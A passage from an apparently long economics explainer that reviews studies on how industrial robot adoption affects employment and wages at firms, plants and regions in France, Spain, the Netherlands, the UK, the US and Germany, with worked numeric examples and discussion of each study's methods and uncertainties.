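Even if robots cause a firm to grow, the industry can lose jobs. In a hypothetical industry, an adopter builds 200,000 cars a year with 4,000 workers and its rivals build 800,000 with 16,000, so everyone starts at 50 cars per worker. The adopter then raises its output by 25 per cent and its workforce by 10 per cent, as in Spain. Total car sales rise by only 1 per cent, or 10,000 cars, so the adopter takes the other 40,000 of its extra sales from its rivals.

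| | Adopter | Rivals | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars before | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cars after | 250,000 | 760,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Workers before | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Workers after | 4,400 | 15,200 | 19,600 |

The adopter gains 400 jobs and its rivals lose 800, so the industry loses 400. If the rivals had lost sales of only 20,000 cars, they would have cut 400 jobs, as many as the adopter added. The industry therefore loses jobs whenever more than 40 per cent of the adopter's extra sales come from its rivals. For cars the proportion is probably much higher, because most people who switch to a cheaper model would otherwise have bought a different new car.

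Job losses at rivals also distort the comparison between firms. If an adopter's workforce grew by 10 per cent and its rivals' shrank by 5 per cent, an economist who used the rivals as the comparison group would report a gain of 15 percentage points, 5 of which would come from the rivals' job losses.

### French adopters and their rivals

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. They used customs records, tax files, a government survey and a list of robot suppliers' customers to identify 598 firms that bought robots. These firms were 1 per cent of the total but accounted for 20 per cent of manufacturing employment. Of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers, 12 bought robots.

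The economists compared adopters with other firms in the same narrowly defined industry, allowing for location, initial size, initial productivity and whether the firm belonged to a larger group. The table combines their main results with results for production workers from the *Online Appendix for “Competing with Robots”*. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Change at adopters relative to other firms, 2010–2015 | Every firm counts equally | Larger employers count more |
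|---|---|---|
| Value added (%) | 20.4 (3.0) | 9.4 (2.5) |
| Hours worked (%) | 10.9 (2.0) | 5.4 (1.7) |
| Labour's share of value added (percentage points) | −4.3 (0.9) | −2.7 (1.2) |
| Number of production workers (%) | 4.6 (3.2) | −8.4 (9.0) |

The right-hand column is more relevant to a carmaker because most of the 598 firms that adopted robots had fewer than 250 workers. It shows about half as much growth in hours as the left-hand column.

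The economists also had price data for exporters. After adopting robots, these firms cut their export prices by 1 to 6 per cent relative to other exporters, depending on how much weight large firms receive. The lower figure is well within the margin of error. The 3 per cent price cut at the invented plant falls within this range, and such cuts are one way adopters could have won customers.

To find out whether rivals lost work, Acemoglu and colleagues measured how much each firm competed with robot adopters:

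exposure = Σ (*m* × *r*)

For each industry in which a firm sells, *m* is the share of the firm's sales made there, and *r* is the share of the industry's sales made by other firms with robots. Suppose a company makes 60 per cent of its sales in car seats, where other firms with robots hold half the market, and 40 per cent in office chairs, where they hold a tenth. Its exposure is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34 per cent. The economists could then compare it with another car-seat maker that sells no office chairs. Both face the same changes in demand for car seats, so a slump in that market can't explain a difference between them.

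When exposure rose by 10 percentage points, a firm's hours of work fell by 2.5 per cent, with a standard error of 1.1. The economists then added up the effects on adopters and rivals:

- Adopters had 20 per cent of employment. With competition taken into account, their hours grew by 3.5 per cent, which adds 0.7 per cent to total employment.
- Average exposure was 15.6 per cent. Multiplied by the estimated effect on rivals, this removes 3.9 per cent of total employment.

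The net loss is 3.2 per cent, but this figure is far from precise. Given the standard error, the loss at rivals alone could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 7 per cent of employment. The online appendix gives net losses of between 1.2 and 4.1 per cent, depending on how finely the economists divide industries and how they calculate the loss. When they simply compared industries that bought more robots with those that bought fewer, they found that employment fell by 1.4 to 2.6 per cent for the same amount of adoption, and neither figure was statistically different from zero at the 5 per cent level.

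The calculation leaves out two groups of jobs that could change the figure in opposite directions. The sample covers only firms active from 2010 to 2015, so it misses jobs lost at rivals that closed. The calculation also excludes jobs that cheaper goods might create in other industries.

The Spanish data also show job losses at rivals. Koch and colleagues estimate that firms without robots lose about 10 per cent of their jobs when adopters' share of industry sales rises from zero to half. The French estimate implies a loss of about 12 per cent for the same change, which is close given that the two studies cover different countries and use different methods. But when Koch and colleagues used the number of robots in each industry instead of adopters' share of sales, the loss at firms without robots was no longer statistically different from zero.

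### Newer studies from the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Two studies from late 2025 both find that firms grow after adopting robots, but their findings differ on what happens to competitors. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used records from 2009 to 2020 on 46,914 Dutch industrial firms, 218 of which adopted robots. Relative to comparable firms, adopters' output rose by about 15 per cent and their hours of work by about 4 per cent, while labour's share of value added fell by nearly 5 percentage points. At firms without robots, a typical increase in competition from adopters (one standard deviation) reduced hours by 6 per cent.

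In the Dutch data, the economists counted a firm as an adopter once its robot imports passed about €2,500 in total, a low threshold given that a robot can cost tens of thousands of euros to install. They also missed firms that bought robots from a Dutch dealer. Some of the supposed non-adopters may therefore have had robots, which would tend to make the measured difference between the groups too small. The results are still close to those from France, and Choi and Maassen, in *Are Robots Special?*, found similar effects on Swedish adopters.

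The British results are more favourable to employment. *Anatomy of Automation* (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025) uses a commercial telephone survey of manufacturing sites, with data on robots from 2014 to 2023. At sites that adopted robots for the first time, employment rose by about 5 per cent in the year of adoption and by about 8 per cent after four years, compared with other sites in the same industry. The result is highly statistically significant. The rise was slightly smaller when the researchers compared adopters only with sites that adopted later, which are more likely to resemble them.

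Baksy and colleagues found no sign that competing sites lost jobs after a site adopted robots. Employment at other sites in the same industry rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. In industries where the share of employees working alongside robots jumped, total employment also tended to rise over the next four years.

Different methods could explain part of the disagreement. The French economists compared firms in the same industry, whereas the British economists compared whole groups of competitors across industries. If demand for an industry's products rises, one firm may buy robots while its competitors hire, and the robots will appear to have helped everyone. Baksy and colleagues reply that these industries were not growing unusually fast beforehand, and that a company needs months or years to plan for robots, so their arrival is unlikely to coincide with a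 sudden rise in demand. That answer is reasonable for a sudden rise, but suppliers often know about a new car model years in advance.

There could also be a real difference between the countries. British adopters may have taken sales mainly from foreign firms, in which case the lost jobs would be outside the survey. The survey has no sales data, so it can't show whether this happened.

The kind of machine may also matter. Baksy and colleagues cite research by Philippe Aghion and others on French spending on all kinds of manufacturing equipment. Aghion and his coauthors also found that investing firms took business from competitors, but employment in their industries rose. Much of that equipment doesn't replace workers the way a robot does, so their research is weaker evidence about robots than the French study of robot purchases.

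The newer studies strengthen the finding that firms that adopt robots grow. They make the effect on whole industries less certain than it appeared in 2020, although estimates for rivals still show losses in three of the four countries that have them.

### What happened to workers at Dutch firms

A firm can add jobs while some of its existing workers lose theirs. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) followed individual employees. They used data from 2000 to 2016 on how much Dutch firms in every private industry except finance spent on automation, which includes much more than robots. Gizmodo reported that an early version of the study covered 36,490 firms and around 5 million workers.

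Firms tend to automate in bursts, with years of low spending in between. Bessen and colleagues compared people who already worked at a firm when a burst began with people at firms that automated later. Both groups worked for firms that chose to automate, so differences between them are less likely to be due to other traits of such firms.

Automation made existing workers more likely to leave their employer. Over five years, they lost wages worth 9 per cent of one year's earnings because they worked fewer days, according to Bessen and colleagues. An earlier draft, *Automatic Reaction*, put the loss at 8 per cent and found little change in wage rates, while a draft from July 2020 put it at 10 per cent. The estimate changed little between drafts, but this does not show its margin of error.

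The 9 per cent is an average over everyone who worked at the firm, and individual losses probably varied widely. The average would be the same if 9 workers in 100 lost a whole year's pay and the other 91 lost nothing. Losses were larger for older workers, those with mid-level education and those at smaller firms. Benefits replaced only part of the lost wages. Even so, *Automatic Reaction* found that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. Investment in computers caused no such losses.

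*Robots and Workers* uses a panel of 333,000 Dutch workers and separates those whose tasks robots could take over, such as manual workers in routine jobs, from the rest. After a firm adopted robots, hourly wages fell by 5.4 per cent for workers in replaceable jobs and rose by 3.4 per cent for the others. Those in replaceable jobs also worked fewer hours and were less likely to stay employed.

Selection affects these figures too. When the economists followed the same individuals over time, the fall in wages shrank to 1 per cent and the rise to 1.5 per cent. Much of the apparent gain from working beside robots arose because firms that later bought them had already been employing people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do.

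### From a firm to one of its plants

The Spanish, French and Dutch employment studies count workers across all of a firm's sites. Suppose a company has two plants with 3,000 workers each. It installs robots at one, moves work there from the other, and increases total employment by 10 per cent, to 6,600, with 4,800 workers at the automated plant and 1,800 at the other. The firm would count as an adopter that added 600 jobs, even though the plant without robots had lost 1,200. Honda transferred work from Sayama to Yorii in a similar way, though automation was not the main reason.

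A company could also cut jobs at the plant with the robots and expand elsewhere. In both cases, the firm's total employment is a poor guide to what happens to the job of someone at a particular site.

The British survey avoids part of this problem because it covers individual sites. But a company that automates one site may move work there from another, so the 8 per cent rise could include jobs transferred within the same company.

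The survey method may also exaggerate the immediate rise. Interviewers contact most sites at least once every three years, and the economists fill the gaps by carrying the last known figures forward. If a site has grown steadily and then bought robots, a single interview may record both its new robots and three years of growth. The data would then show a jump in employment in the year of adoption even if the robots had no effect. Comparisons with sites that adopted later don't remove this problem, because the jump appears only when an interviewer records the change.

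### Production workers, technicians and managers

The mix of workers at a plant can also change in ways that total employment doesn't show. In the United Kingdom, Baksy and colleagues found no clear change in manufacturing workers' share of manufacturing, engineering and design jobs at sites that adopted robots for the first time. The share fell slightly, but it had been falling before the robots arrived. If total employment rose by 8 per cent and the share stayed the same, the number of manufacturing workers must have risen too.

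The evidence from German plants is similar. In *Robots, occupations, and worker age*, Deng, Müller and colleagues combined plant data on robots with employment records and found no job losses in any occupational or age group. The effects were most favourable for young workers and people in the least routine jobs. But turnover among low-skilled workers rose sharply, so a plant can keep the same number of low-skilled jobs while many of the people in them change. This fits the Dutch finding that existing workers became more likely to leave.

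In France, the effect on the number of production workers is unclear. The estimate was slightly positive when all firms had equal weight and negative when larger employers had more weight, and both results were within the margin of error. Production workers' share of employment fell by 1.6 percentage points at the average adopter, so other staff gained most from the growth. In Spain, by contrast, low-skilled and high-skilled employment grew by similar amounts.

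Koch and colleagues cite the economist Anders Humlum, who found that Danish firms that used robots replaced production workers with engineers, researchers and skilled technicians. He estimates that robots account for a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of Danish employment since 1990.

There is less evidence on managers, and the British survey has no separate category for them. In Canada, firms that invested in robots employed fewer managers and more non-managerial staff. They may have needed fewer managers because robots work at a steady pace and require less supervision than people.

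Most of these results concern firms or sites that bought their first robots. Large car plants have used robots for decades, so the effects of adding more machines may be a better guide to their future. Baksy and colleagues could test this only for computer-controlled machine tools, which cut and drill metal, because the survey doesn't count each site's robots. At sites that already had such tools and bought more, employment rose by about 9 per cent over four years, but manufacturing workers' share of jobs fell by about 8 percentage points over six years.

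Those two changes can leave a growing plant with fewer people on the shop floor. If a site grows from 1,000 workers to 1,090 while the share in manufacturing falls from 70 to 62 per cent, its manufacturing workforce shrinks from 700 to about 676. Baksy and colleagues suggest that companies first fit new machines into their existing routines and only later reorganise the work around them. If the same is true of robots, studies that follow adopters for only four or five years may miss much of the effect on production workers.

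## Robots and employment across US commuting zones

Between 1990 and 2007, employment and wages did worse in US regions whose industries adopted many robots than in other regions. The earlier figures of about six jobs lost per robot locally and 3.3 nationally come from a study of these regions, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020). After about 2010, the effect on employment seems to have faded or reversed.

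Regional employment figures cover firms that grow after adopting robots, local competitors that shrink, and the shops where their workers spend money, so they can show job losses that a study of adopters would miss. But the regions with the most robots are mostly car-making regions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of robots from other changes in the car industry.

### How the study measures exposure to robots

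Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where most residents both live and work. Their robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which surveys robot suppliers. The counts cover 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. They include only reprogrammable machines, so they exclude equipment such as Ford's transfer machines.

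The IFR does not count robots by commuting zone. The economists instead estimated each zone's robot exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure = Σ (*s* × *P*)

For each industry, *s* is its share of the zone's workers before most of the robots arrived. *P* is the industry's "adjusted penetration", the rise in robots per thousand workers beyond what growth in output would explain:

*P* = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) − *g* × *R*₀

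*R*₀ and *R*₁ are the numbers of robots at the start and end of the period, per thousand workers employed in the industry in 1990, and *g* is the growth in the industry's output. The last term removes the robots that the industry would have bought to make more of the same product in the same way.

A hypothetical zone has 120,000 workers, 12,000 of them in car manufacturing. Across the whole car industry, robots rise from 20 to 90 per thousand workers while output grows by half. The industry's adjusted penetration is then 70 − 0.5 × 20 = 60.

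| Industry | Share of the zone's workers (%) | Adjusted penetration | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturing | 10 | 60 | 6.00 |
| Metal products | 5 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Everything else | 85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Whole zone | 100 | – | 6.57 |

If the car workers were in "everything else" instead, exposure would be 0.59, so the car industry adds about six robots per thousand workers. Among real zones, exposure in Detroit, near the top of the range, is about nine robots per thousand workers higher than in West Palm Beach, Florida, near the bottom.

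The economists then tested whether more exposed zones had larger falls in hourly wages and in the employment-to-population ratio, here the share of people with a private-sector job. They allowed for differences in age, education, race, region and the importance of manufacturing. They ended the main analysis in 2007 to exclude the Great Recession.

### Why the study uses European robots

Companies sometimes buy robots for reasons that also affect employment directly. For example, a carmaker might automate because its union has won higher wages. If the higher wages also led it to cut jobs, a simple comparison would make the robots appear responsible for all the cuts. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, shows that wages influence decisions to buy robots. When minimum wages rose by 10 per cent, manufacturers' robot adoption rose by roughly 8 per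 cent relative to its average rate.

To get around this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. Better robots are useful in both Italy and the United States, but a wage dispute in Michigan is unlikely to make an Italian factory buy them. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience might be a poor guide to American industry.

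They combined the European figures with each US zone's industries in 1970, before robots could have changed them much, to predict the zone's exposure to robots without relying on recent American decisions. Each additional robot per thousand workers in the European measure went with about 1.15 more in the US measure and a fall of 0.45 percentage points in the employment-to-population ratio. Dividing 0.45 by 1.15 gives the instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of one more US robot per thousand workers, a fall of 0.39 points.

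European data also filled a gap in the US data, since the IFR has robot counts by industry from 1993 for several European countries but only from 2004 for the United States.

### Six workers locally, 3.3 nationally

One more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones (standard error 0.09). Hourly wages fell by 0.77 per cent (standard error 0.15).

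Only some people work, so one robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people. Dividing 3.9 lost jobs per thousand people by 0.6 gives 6.5 jobs per robot, which the economists describe as "about six". (Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gives 6.6, probably because of rounding.) If the invented zone has 200,000 people of working age, its car industry's 720 extra robots would lower employment by about 4,700 compared with a similar zone without a car industry.

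Most of the lost jobs were outside factories. Manufacturing accounted for 0.16 points of the 0.45-point fall in the employment-to-population ratio. By that proportion, each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs and four in businesses such as shops, construction firms and personal services. These businesses lose customers when factory workers lose jobs or earn less.

The losses were larger for men than for women and fell mainly on manual workers such as assemblers, welders, machinists and people who move materials. The economists found no occupation in which local employment clearly rose to compensate. They were surprised to find no gain even for people with a master's degree or doctorate.

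The national estimate is smaller because a comparison between zones leaves out benefits that all zones share. Suppose robots cut the employment-to-population ratio by 3 percentage points in an exposed zone, but cheaper goods raise it by 1 point everywhere. The ratio falls by 2 points in the exposed zone and rises by 1 point in an unexposed zone. The gap between them is 3 points, but if the zones have equal populations, the average ratio falls by only half a point.

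Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe the benefit shared across zones, so they estimated it with a model in which zones trade with each other. They assumed that robots cut costs by 30 per cent and that each robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. In this model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs for the roughly 120,000 robots that US companies added between 1993 and 2007. The economists advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones, because the national figures rest on more assumptions.

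### Why the 2017 version gave different numbers

News reports and policy papers often quote an earlier version of the study. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and Jobs*, found almost the same local effect but gave a much wider range for the national one:

| Estimate | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Local jobs lost per robot | 6.2 | about 6 |
| National jobs lost per robot | 3 to 5.6 | 3.3 |
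| National fall in employment-to-population ratio, per robot per thousand workers (percentage points) | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.2 |
| National fall in wages, per robot per thousand workers (%) | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.42 |

The economists changed how they used the European data between 2017 and 2020, but this had little effect on the local result. In 2017 they used the 30th percentile of robot use among nine countries, because it was close to the overall US level, and did not adjust for output growth. In 2020 they used the average of five countries and adjusted for output growth.

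Changes to the model matter more for the national figures. The 2017 estimate of 5.6 includes job losses in every industry. The estimate of 3 includes only losses in the industries most exposed to robots, on the assumption that losses elsewhere came from weak local spending. The 2020 model includes local services directly, so the economists no longer had to choose between the two estimates.

The earlier model also implied that robots must reduce national employment. Its formula makes the effect on employment proportional to π − 1, where π is the share of cost that a company saves by using a robot instead of a worker, and π is below 1 unless robots are free. In the 2020 model, employment can rise if the savings are large enough. The newer estimate is the better one to use, though it still depends heavily on how much money robots save.

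### How much depends on car manufacturing

The share of workers in car manufacturing explains 67 per cent of the variation in exposure to robots between commuting zones. Much of the study in effect compares places with and without car factories.

In the 2017 version, the exposure measure keeps about 68 per cent of its variation when car manufacturing is left out. This is compatible with the other version's figure because the two versions measure exposure differently, and the percentages don't have to add up to 100. Zones with car plants often have metal and plastics plants too, so some of the variation in those industries overlaps with the variation in cars.

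Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether the car industry accounted for the result by splitting exposure into two parts and estimating an effect for each. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers in the European measure, with standard errors in brackets.

| Source of exposure | Employment-to-population ratio (percentage points) | Hourly wages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturing | −0.46 (0.07) | −0.91 (0.12) |
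| All other industries | −0.37 (0.12) | −0.72 (0.33) |

The estimated effects of robots are similar in the car industry and in other industries, so the result does not come from cars alone. The estimates for other industries are less certain, with a range of −0.13 to −0.61 points for employment within two standard errors. When the analysis treats 1990–2000 and 2000–2007 as separate periods, the effect of robots in other industries on wages is no longer statistically different from zero.

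The result also holds without Detroit and a few similar places. When the economists dropped the ten most exposed zones, nine of them in Michigan or Ohio, the fall in employment grew from 0.45 to 0.57 points.

### Earlier trends and Chinese imports

If car-making regions were already declining before the robots arrived, Acemoglu and Restrepo could have mistaken that decline for an effect of automation. They therefore tested whether exposure to robots after 1993 was related to changes in employment between 1970 and 1990. The estimate was close to zero (0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.07), so an existing decline could account for at most about 30 per cent of the later effect. The test is less reassuring when small zones count as much as large ones. The estimated earlier decline is then 0.22 points, which is not statistically different from zero but is about two-fifths of the later effect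 estimated the same way.

Imports from China also eliminated many American factory jobs in these years, but mostly in different industries. Within manufacturing, industries that adopted more robots tended to face smaller increases in Chinese imports. Adding Chinese imports and the share of routine jobs to the analysis barely changed the estimated effect of robots, from −0.43 to −0.45 points. The economists estimate that Chinese imports reduced employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

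Output grew in robot-using industries, with value added in car manufacturing, plastics and chemicals, and metal products rising by 2 to 4 per cent a year between 1992 and 2007. This is evidence against another possible explanation, falling demand for those industries' products.

The estimated effect of robots on employment is about 30 per cent smaller without an adjustment for textiles, paper and printing. These industries used few robots but lost many jobs to imports and digital media, so the zones that depended on them make robot-using zones look better by comparison.

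### Objections to the data and the method

About 30 per cent of the robots in the data have no recorded industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo assigned them to industries in the same proportions as the rest. Before 2010, the US figures also include Canada and Mexico. The economists defend the data on the grounds that the United States makes up more than 90 per cent of the North American market and that random errors in the US data should not bias an estimate based on European adoption.

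A more basic weakness is that the study has no count of the robots in each zone. As a check, the economists used data on robot integrators, the companies that install and program the machines. More exposed zones had more integrators, which suggests that the formula identifies places with more robots but doesn't show how accurate its estimates are.

The counts also leave out software and single-purpose machines. If factories bought these along with robots, the estimated effect of robots could include theirs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that investment in computers and in equipment as a whole did not reduce employment, and that accounting for it hardly changed their results. In the 2017 version, they acknowledged that the estimates might still include the effects of other technology that companies adopted because of robots.

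A weakness of the exposure method is that European data remove the influence of purely American events, but not of events that affected the same industry on both continents. Tougher competition from Asian carmakers, for example, could have pushed European factories to automate while reducing employment in Michigan. The results were similar when the economists allowed for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea. They also acknowledge that, because the car industry has so much weight in their estimates, other shocks to car-making regions could affect the results. Their best evidence against this concern is that results for other industries are similar, though less precise.

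The study covers 722 zones but only 19 industries, and every zone with a car plant gets its robot exposure from the same national trend. If something other than robots hurt the car industry, all these zones would suffer together, so they can't be counted as independent pieces of evidence. Acemoglu and Restrepo recalculated their standard errors with a method that allows for this and found no systematic difference.

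That method works well only with many unrelated industries, as Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, point out. They used almost the same design for 2004 to 2016 and calculated how much each industry contributed to their estimate. Cars accounted for about 72 per cent. The effective number of industries is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

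1 ÷ (0.72² + 0.01) ≈ 1.9

The 0.01 is roughly the combined contribution of the other 18 industries, so the design in effect compares about two industries rather than 19. When Altindag and colleagues tried the recommended method, it gave standard errors far smaller than the usual ones. They concluded that it probably understated the uncertainty, and they treat this as an unsolved limitation. The same limitation probably applies to the 2020 study, where cars have a weight of 50 to 90 per cent. The true margin of error around "six workers per robot" is therefore likely to be wider than the published one.

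### Longer periods

The estimated effect on employment is smaller over a longer period. For 1990 to 2014, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the local employment-to-population ratio by 0.25 percentage points, or about four jobs per robot, compared with 0.39 points over the shorter period. The estimated fall in wages is larger, at 1.13 per cent instead of 0.77. They suggest that employers in these zones hired some people back as wages fell.

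Altindag and colleagues later found a change of direction in the effect of robot exposure on employment, which they measured in 557 commuting zones over four shorter periods. The figures are in percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, with standard errors in brackets.

| Period | All working-age people | Ages 55 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | −0.19 (0.04) | −0.26 (0.08) |
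| 2007–2010 | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.10 (0.10) |
| 2010–2013 | +0.14 (0.03) | +0.16 (0.05) |
| 2013–2016 | +0.20 (0.04) | +0.32 (0.07) |

Over the whole period, the effect was a small gain of 0.10 points, just within the margin of error. The early losses fit the 2020 study, but the later gains show that its results may not apply to other decades.

However, robots may not have caused these gains. Car manufacturing took 81 per cent of the robots installed in US industry between 2004 and 2016, and after 2009 it was recovering from a deep recession. Zones with many car workers would have gained jobs in those years even without new robots. The table also uses each zone's exposure over all 12 years for every period, so it doesn't compare the jobs gained in 2013–2016 with the robots installed in those years.

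Other studies of these years also find gains. ITIF's *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16 Jobs* (2023) summarises research by John Chung and Yong Suk Lee, who found that the effect turned from negative to positive between 2005 and 2016. The think tank's headline figure is far larger than the 0.10-point gain in the 2026 study, which is about 1.7 jobs per robot by the conversion Acemoglu and Restrepo use. Research by The Century Foundation, another think tank, found that robot adoption after the Great Recession was associated with employment gains for some groups of workers without a college degree.

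### Early retirement and disability benefits

Many of the people who lost work in the earlier period stopped looking for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about three-quarters of those out of work because of robots left the labour force, while a quarter were unemployed. At six jobs lost per robot, that means about 4.5 people left the labour force for each robot. In *Robots and Non-Participation*, Di Giacomo and Lerch find a similar effect, with each robot pushing four US workers out of the labour force between 1993 and 2014. In the regions with the most automation, they left through early retirement or disability insurance.

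These estimates depend on the method used. An earlier paper by Lerch, *Robots and nonparticipation in the US*, estimated that each robot displaced two workers. It found no evidence that displaced workers moved away, and it found that more young people went into further education.

Altindag and colleagues studied applications for Social Security Disability Insurance, a federal benefit for people whose health prevents them from working. Between 2004 and 2016, each additional robot per thousand workers reduced annual applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. Applications fell most among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment also rose most. Across the 557 zones, this amounts to about 35,000 fewer applications a year, which the economists value at $3.4 billion in expected benefits and health-care costs.

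Robots may have taken over some of the heavy work that injures people, or a stronger job market may have given older workers a reason to stay. The study can't separate these explanations. Its results for applications remained when the economists accounted for changes in car industry employment, which makes them more convincing than its finding of employment gains.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Di Giacomo and Lerch looked at what happened to people who left work, whereas Altindag and colleagues counted applications from everyone in a zone. The timing also differs, since applications fell only in comparisons that ran to 2014 or later, after most of the period in which robots were reducing employment.

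### Why these results can't predict layoffs at one plant

The estimate of six jobs lost per robot covers the whole commuting zone, not just the plant that installs the robots. If a plant installs 100 robots, the estimate implies 600 lost jobs across the zone. About 200 of them would be in manufacturing, and those could be at any factory in the zone. The other 400 would be in businesses such as shops and building firms.

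A commuting zone can lose jobs overall even while its plants that adopt robots are hiring. In *Robots and Work*, Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025) studied US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022. Employment at plants that adopted robots rose by about 15 per cent compared with similar plants that did not, while plants without robots lost jobs.

The exposure formula also doesn't use data on individual plants. Two zones with the same mix of industries get the same score, even if one has a highly automated car factory and the other has one with hardly any robots. The employment-to-population ratio can fall without layoffs if workers retire and young people aren't hired. Forecasting jobs at a particular plant requires its planned output and the change in its labour per car, neither of which can be calculated from the zone's robot exposure.

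## Robots and employment in Germany and Japan

Germany and Japan did not have job losses like those in the United States, where about six local jobs were lost per robot. In Germany, each additional robot was associated with about two fewer factory jobs, but growth in service jobs in the same region offset the loss. In Japan, employment rose most in the industries where robots became cheaper. Both results are uncertain, because the German estimates have wide margins of error and the Japanese result is much weaker without the last five years of data.

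### German regions from 1994 to 2014

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's regional method to 402 German counties. They took employment from social security records, which cover private-sector employees, and robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics. They predicted robot adoption using data from seven other European countries, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo's American study used five.

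Germany has long had more robots per worker than the United States. Its car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers over 20 years, compared with about 4.6 per thousand in the average county. The places most exposed to robots were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have large plants.

| Industry | Change in jobs per additional robot | Range within two standard errors |
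|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −3.8 to +0.4 |
| All other industries | +2.0 | −1.1 to +5.2 |
| Total | +0.3 | −1.9 to +2.5 |

The often-quoted figure of two factory jobs lost per robot comes from an earlier draft, *German Robots*. In the later version, the loss is 2.0 jobs before accounting for investment in computers and communications equipment, and 1.7 after.

The ranges in the table allow for shocks that hit regions with similar industries at the same time. Overall, Germany could have lost nearly two jobs per robot or gained more than two. Even the largest loss in that range is much smaller than the American loss of six. Dauth and colleagues estimate that robots displaced about half as many factory workers in Germany as in the United States. Service jobs fell in American regions exposed to robots but rose in exposed German regions.

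Robots also account for only a small part of the decline in German manufacturing jobs. At the estimated rates, 4.6 robots per thousand workers would remove 2 to 3 per cent of a region's manufacturing jobs. Regional manufacturing employment fell by an average of about 17 per cent over the period, with larger regions given more weight.

### Where the service jobs came from

Nearly 90 per cent of the growth outside manufacturing was in business services, such as information technology, cleaning and security. Hotels, restaurants and other consumer services hardly grew. One explanation is that firms with robots produced more and bought more services from local suppliers.

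Outsourcing may also explain some of the new service jobs. If a car plant moves its cleaners to a contractor's payroll, they count as service workers even though their work hasn't changed. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that automation may have encouraged such moves, but they did not measure how many of the new service jobs came about this way.

The car industry accounts for almost all of the service growth. Robots in car plants and in other factories were associated with similar losses of manufacturing jobs, but each additional car-industry robot per thousand workers was associated with a 0.71 per cent rise in service employment, compared with 0.07 per cent for robots in other industries. The economists suggest that robots raised productivity more in car plants, perhaps because German carmakers export so much and could expand their sales. These estimates are also imprecise, so they are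 weak evidence that car regions did better than others.

Earlier trends don't explain the lost factory jobs. Between 1984 and 1994, the regions of western Germany that later had the most exposure to robots were, if anything, adding manufacturing jobs faster than others. They were also adding service jobs faster, so part of the later growth in services may have continued a trend that began before the robots arrived. Allowing for earlier growth reduced the estimated gain in services from 0.68 to 0.54 per cent.

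### Who lost the factory jobs

A hypothetical region of 100,000 workers, which adds 500 robots, shows how total employment can hold steady while factories shrink:

| | Without the robots | With the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | 30,000 | 29,150 |
| Other jobs | 70,000 | 71,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,150 |

The region's factories have 850 fewer jobs, but it is possible that no factory worker moved into services. If 850 workers retire and the factories don't replace them, young people who would once have taken those jobs can start work in services instead.

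Something similar happened in Germany. Dauth and colleagues divided the change in manufacturing employment by what each worker was doing in 1994. Each figure is the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of 1994 manufacturing employment.

| Manufacturing workers in 2014 | Effect of robots (%) |
|---|---|
| Still at their 1994 plant | +0.17 |
| In manufacturing in 1994, now at another plant | −0.25 |
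| Entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.25 |
| Came from other industries, other regions or unemployment | −0.14 |
| Total | −0.47 |

More of the existing workers stayed at their plants, while fewer found work at other factories. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so more than four-fifths of the loss in manufacturing jobs came from people who never joined the sector. A plant could therefore add robots without laying anyone off and still offer fewer jobs to school-leavers.

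About three-quarters of the rise in people staying at their plant came from people who had changed occupation by 2014, often to one that typically paid more and involved less routine work. Young people's education also changed. For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of workers aged 30 or under with a university degree rose by about 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09. In a region with average exposure, that is a shift of about half a percentage point over 20 years.

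### Pay and careers of German factory workers

Regional average pay can be misleading because automation changes who is employed. Dauth and colleagues therefore also followed 720,562 people for 20 years from 1994, when they were 22 to 44 years old and worked in manufacturing. They compared workers in industries that added many robots (about 26 per thousand workers) with those in industries that added few (between 5 and 6 per thousand).

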